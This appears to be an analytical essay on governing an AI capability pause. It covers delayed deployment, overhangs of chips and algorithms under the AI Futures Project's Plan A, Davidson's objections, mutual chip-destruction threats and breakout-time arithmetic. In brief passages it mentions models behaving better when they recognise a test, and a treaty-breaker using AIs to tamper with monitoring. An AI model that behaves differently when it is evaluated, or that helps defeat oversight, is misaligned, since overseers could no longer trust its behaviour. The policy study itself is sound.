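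The growth equation gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers a company can run rises in proportion to software efficiency. With a delay, the company has only as many researchers as its older software allowed. With λ at 0.7, the delay at first cuts the pace of progress by these amounts:

| Software improvement per year without the delay | 14-day delay | Nine-month delay |
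|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3% | 44% |
| 10-fold | 6% | 70% |
| 100-fold | 12% | 91% |

A delay therefore slows a fast takeoff much more than it slows ordinary progress. The group says that people who doubt AI will improve itself quickly may accept the rule because they would expect to lose little from it.

The calculation overstates the effect, because a company could still improve an old model. It could make the model need less compute, so that the same chips could run more copies, and get more ability from it through better tools and longer reasoning. The company would shift effort from building models to running them well. The delay also does not set an upper limit on ability, because after nine months each new model would be used to develop the next.

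### Allowing AI to work only on safety

The remaining option is to limit what the AI does research on. People who want to stop at human level usually hope that AI will do alignment research during the plateau, so they would like it to work on safety and not on capabilities.

Dickens doubts that this works, because AI able to speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, and probably by more. Capability gains are easier to measure, and AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) makes this argument more fully. The best models' scores on one test of software repair rose from about 20% when it appeared in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. An AI researcher can try a change, check such a score and keep what works. A model's honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define and harder to score.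 A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in use. Alignment research also has to settle questions that no experiment can answer alone, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

Some safety research does have scores. Lermen mentions a benchmark for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Lermen also reports that Anthropic has run thousands of AI agents in parallel to propose and refine ideas for weak-to-strong supervision, an open alignment problem in which a weaker model has to supervise a stronger one. So AI agents already work on some safety problems, but this also supports Dickens's first claim, because an agent that can try out ideas for supervising a model can try out ideas for raising that model's programming score.

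Not all capability research has a clear score either, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested failed on open-ended questions in AI research. AI may speed up whatever research has a clear score, whether or not it is capability research. Lermen's conclusion still follows if capability research has more such scores, which seems likely. Human-level AI would by definition have better judgement than those agents, so the gap might be smaller by the time a plateau began.

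A rule that limits AI to safety research is hard to rely on if it has any gaps. If AI could do capability research 20 times as fast as people did, and 5% of its effort went into capabilities despite the rule, that 5% would equal all the former human effort, before subtracting any losses from doing the work in parallel.

A leak of that size could easily come from work that nobody could classify. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies could not evade, but conclude that the boundary is too fuzzy to define exactly. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress, and they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That exemption is risky if many useful algorithms need only a few chips.

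Westover and Sheffield note that they could meet all their requirements simply by defining capability research as everything an AI company does. They reject this definition partly because it would stop companies from using their remaining computing power to improve safety, and having AI do safety research was the main reason for stopping at human level.

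## What unused chips and algorithms do to a long pause

A ban on training stronger AI models does not always stop companies from collecting more chips. Suppose a treaty bars a company with 100,000 chips from training stronger models but lets it buy chips to serve its customers. If its stock triples every year, it will own about 24 million chips after five years. If it then breaks the treaty, it can train with 243 times as much computing power as it had when the treaty began.

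Researchers use the term *overhang* for computing power or known algorithms that nobody is using to advance AI but that somebody could suddenly start using. A cap that holds AI at human level may work as well in the tenth year as in the first. But if the overhang has grown by then, AI would advance much faster after the cap failed than it would have in the first year.

### What Plan A halts and what it lets grow

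Much of the argument about overhang concerns *AI 2040* because Plan A, the course it recommends, would deliberately let the stock of chips grow. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 if the United States and China had not stepped in.

The two governments move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, they set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it together at the same rate. From about 2030 they largely halt software progress, so AI improves mainly because companies train it on more chips. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts, and hold it there until about 2040 while AI systems work on alignment. Companies have to publish their research. The world's total computing power grows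 throughout, about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and between 1.3-fold and 2-fold a year after that.

The planners do not stop everything, because they expect any deal to break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026. It also predicts that chips and algorithms will improve until a university laboratory could train a dangerous system. By then, inspectors could not find everyone who might do so.

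Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explains the preference for chips over algorithms in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments can destroy chips, but "you can't really uninvent algorithms". Improvements in AI that come from new methods last, whatever happens to the treaty.

Kokotajlo also suspects that new methods are more dangerous than bigger models. Today's models write out their reasoning in words, which lets people check it. A more efficient design might reason in "neuralese", researchers' term for strings of numbers that nobody can read. Familiar safety techniques would probably work on a larger model of the current kind but might fail on a new kind.

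Extra chips could also make safer designs practical. If a safer design needed ten times as much compute, a company could make up the difference in about 17 months with the stock of chips growing fivefold a year. This argument is weaker for the plateau itself, because at about 1.6-fold a year, the middle of the later range, making up the same difference would take five years.

### The dry tinder objection

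Tom Davidson accepts that growing by compute has large safety benefits, but thinks it could make the pause much more fragile. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the new data centres to flammable buildings that a city puts up while it holds back a fire. Davidson's arithmetic is short:

1. The world has about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 100 times as much again by 2040.
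2. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.
3. So if the deal collapses in 2033, the explosion runs 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as it would have in 2030. In 2040 it runs 25 × 25 = 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600.
4. An explosion that would have taken a year takes about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

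The plan's own growth rates support these figures. Three years of fivefold annual growth give a total of 126, slightly above Davidson's 100, and a speed-up of 29. By 2040 the total is about 10,000 at the middle growth rate. The speed-up would be about 240 at the low end of the range for the later years and about 1,600 at the high end.

Most of the uncertainty lies in the second step. The AI Futures Project's range for the effect of a tenfold cut in compute was 3.5 to 8. If a tenfold increase works the same way in reverse, small differences in that factor matter a great deal after four tenfold increases:

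| Speed-up per tenfold increase in compute | A one-year explosion in 2033 | The same explosion in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

Kokotajlo's guess is close to the top row. Kokotajlo says that if companies were a year from superintelligence in 2029, they might be about a month from it in 2033. The two sides agree that the danger grows quickly but differ by about a factor of two on how quickly.

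The standard growth equation gives nearly the same answer as Davidson. When AI does all the research, the pace of progress rises with the number of chips to the power λ, the parameter for losses from parallel work. At λ = 0.7, a tenfold increase in chips makes progress 5.0 times as fast. This agreement adds less support than it seems, because both assume that AI researchers can turn any amount of extra compute into progress.

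More projects could also be capable of causing an intelligence explosion. In 2040, a project with 1% of the world's chips would have 100 times as much computing power as the whole world had in 2030. The chips would also be spread more widely. Forethought puts the American share at 80% before the deal and 35% in 2040, while the share held by countries other than the United States and China rises from 12% to 45%. Inspectors would have to watch each extra project, and rivals may fear it enough to break the deal first.

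How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that if an explosion in 2030 were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making a later one 100 times as fast could hardly make things worse. But suppose a shortage of chips for experiments would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%. Plan A would remove that shortage, so a collapse of the deal could set off an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

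### Algorithms that people know but may not use

Plan A would also create a second overhang, of unused algorithms. Companies would be allowed to look for new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a consortium of governments would decide which are too dangerous to use. A company that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones at once.

Even slow research would build up a large stock of unused algorithms during a long pause, since gains of 50% a year would compound to about 58-fold in ten years. Davidson says someone who broke the pause would get the benefit almost instantly. That is true of methods for running a model more cheaply, but a new network design or training method would first need a training run. With thousands of times as many chips, that run might take only days.

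The planners hoped that publication would keep the stock of unused algorithms small, because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals get free. But researchers like to publish, so openness may also encourage research. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a member of the team has conceded that algorithmic progress would have to be slowed mainly by regulation rather than openness.

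Another commenter there doubts that regulators could manage it. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its chatbot smoother. Academics suspect that the model has also become more intelligent, but the American regulator has 200 staff and a long list of other complaints to handle. By the time it acts, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The commenter expects this kind of oversight to slow progress by no more than a factor of two.

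If companies could still improve their algorithms during a pause, they would either use the gains, pushing AI past human level, or store them up. A ban on algorithm research, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would avoid this overhang of unused algorithms.

### Why a late explosion might be slower, or safer

More chips do not shorten every step in a round of improvement. Suppose a one-year explosion consists of four rounds, each with one week that extra chips cannot shorten. Davidson's speed-ups then apply to only 48 of the 52 weeks, so the explosion takes about six weeks in 2033 instead of two, and about four weeks in 2040 instead of 14 hours. If the fixed wait is only a day per round, the explosion takes 18 days in 2033 and a little under five days in 2040.

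An intelligence explosion within a single day looks unlikely unless AI researchers can get around nearly every delay. But a company breaking a treaty would skip outside testing, and the remaining delays might not add up to weeks. The fixed waits also change when warning time is lost. With a one-week wait per round, nearly all of the loss happens by 2033, so ending the build-up after that would help very little.

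The AI Futures Project's main answer to the overhang is a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build in a country such as Canada, so that each could seize or destroy its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's home territory. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the new chips and be left with roughly the hardware they had before it.

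For this to work, governments have to notice cheating within days and act at once. Kokotajlo relies on openness to expose cheating. Research centres would publish logs of their activity as it happened, and rival companies would have a strong incentive to search them. Davidson worries that a cheat would use millions of expert-level AIs to help find weaknesses in the monitoring and tamper with it, and would copy out its model weights before anyone destroyed the chips. Destroying the chips would remove the chip overhang, but the cheat would keep its new model and everyone would keep the forbidden algorithms.

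Davidson doubts even more that governments would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence discourages a country from striking first because its enemy will strike back. The same logic would discourage a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would then destroy the punisher's data centres too. China would also weaken its position relative to the United States. In 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but if both countries were left with only the old chips they had in storage, it would have a tenth as much.

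Punishing a cheat would also do more harm each year. By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and most people depend on payments from an economy run by AI and robots. A cheat could rebuild quickly unless its rival also destroyed the cheat's chip factories and robots, so Davidson concludes that punishment would mean destroying most of the physical economy. The threat would therefore become harder to believe while warning times became shorter. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without human approval. That would make it more credible, but a false alarm could then ruin both countries.

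Kokotajlo agrees that the costs of destroying chips are huge and thinks they should be, because governments would otherwise destroy one another's chips over trade disputes. In the interview, he says the threat could fail if a new American president accepted a company's argument that it could build superintelligence safely. Other governments would be only half convinced, but none would wreck the world economy over a risk that probably wouldn't materialise.

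Kokotajlo would still prefer that outcome to today's race, because governments and scientists would have had years to study the problem. This is a good reply if the danger comes mainly from ignorance about alignment, since a fast explosion with sound methods may be safer than a slow one without them. But it is a reason to adopt the plan as preparation for the end of the pause, and does not show that the pause would last.

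### Freezing chips instead of software

Davidson's alternative reverses the plan by having governments ban new AI data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, companies could start building chips again, but they would have no stock of unused chips, and factories and data centres take a long time to build.

The main drawback is reduced safety, because companies would have to improve AI with the kind of new methods that Kokotajlo fears, and would have no spare compute for safer but less efficient designs. Davidson replies that people will eventually have to either learn to align neuralese systems or leave those methods as a permanent overhang.

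Under the alternative, algorithms could also leak. A researcher can carry an algorithm across a border in their head, whereas an AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs as much power as a town. Every software improvement the legal companies made could reach a hidden project with few chips. Davidson suggests better security, favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing software and chips together so that the software runs badly on anyone else's hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' results give some hope for the second measure, since much of the gain from the Transformer appeared only in large training runs.

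Davidson is unsure which plan is safer, but would start with a freeze on chips because it is easier to change course from there. Governments could allow more data centres if software turned out to be too dangerous, whereas if Plan A did, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that whole economies relied on. Kokotajlo calls this alternative to Plan A very reasonable and would be very happy with it.

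One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and the machines that make them. The commenter estimates that rebuilding and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. Another person warns in reply that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then matter much more, because nobody else would have anything better. The first commenter answers that such chips probably wear out after about five years, and that the project could not easily replace them.

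### Breakout time

These plans are easier to compare using *breakout time*, a measure from nuclear negotiations. It is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb, starting from what it is allowed to keep. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep breakout time at about a year or more. For AI, it is how long a skilled team would need to get past the ceiling, starting from the models, chips and algorithms within its reach. A pause can survive cheating only if breakout time is longer than other governments need to notice and stop the cheating.

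Better AI speeds up a team's remaining research, whereas having half the uranium it needs does not help a country enrich the rest any faster. A higher ceiling on AI capability therefore shortens breakout time, because the team has less research left to do and may do it faster.

The growth equation gives a rough comparison of the two plans. Suppose dangerous AI needs software 1,000 times as efficient as in 2030, and a company breaking out in 2030 would take a year to get there. Let λ be 0.7 and the returns to research be 1, so the growing difficulty of finding new ideas exactly cancels the benefit of better AI researchers. Under Plan A, the legal software stays at its 2030 level while chips multiply. Under the alternative, chips stay fixed while software improves 1.5-fold a year.

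| Year of the breach | Breakout time under Plan A | Breakout time with chips frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2033 | 12 days | 10 months |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 5 months |

Freezing chips gives a much longer breakout time than Plan A, and this holds under large changes in the assumptions. Even if each of four rounds includes a week that nobody can shorten, Plan A's breakout time in 2040 is only about a month. With returns to research between 0.7 and 1.4, the frozen-chip plan gives three to eight months. The comparison also favors Plan A, because it leaves out the forbidden algorithms and the gains from larger training runs before the ceiling stops rising.

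The frozen-chip plan is not strictly a plateau, though, because AI keeps getting closer to the danger. This shortens breakout time, and how fast it falls depends on how well governments control software. If they could do no more than halve today's pace of software improvement, breakout time in 2040 would be about two and a half months. A government that wanted AI to stay at human level would eventually have to stop software improvement as well.

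The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the rest would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion. The growth equation gives a similar result. With 1.5% of the chips, a secret project would need about 19 years to do what a project cheating openly could do in one. But if ten years of legal software improvements leaked to the secret project, it would need only about eight years. Under Plan A it would gain less from legal software, though it could read about the forbidden algorithms.

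Kokotajlo points out that anyone who thinks a small hidden team could reach superintelligence in two years should also expect today's giant companies to get there in a few months. If progress depends heavily on chips, hidden projects are slow and governments can control AI by controlling data centres. But the same dependence makes the overhang under Plan A more dangerous, because having 10,000 times as many chips would then speed up a breach much more.

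Governments could base the rules on breakout time. They would set a minimum, such as one year, and whenever their estimate fell below it, they would withdraw the strongest model or reduce the number of chips that anyone may use for research. At λ = 0.7, doubling the breakout time would require cutting usable chips by about 63%. The estimates are so rough that a government wanting to be confident of one year might have to aim for two or three.

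Plan A could meet such a rule only if most of its new chips were useless to a cheat. 80,000 Hours says engineers should develop kits that would restrict existing data centres to running finished models. The restricted chips could serve customers but not train a successor. Restricting chips would not remove the whole overhang, because a cheat could still use them to run millions of AI researchers, though with relatively few chips for experiments.
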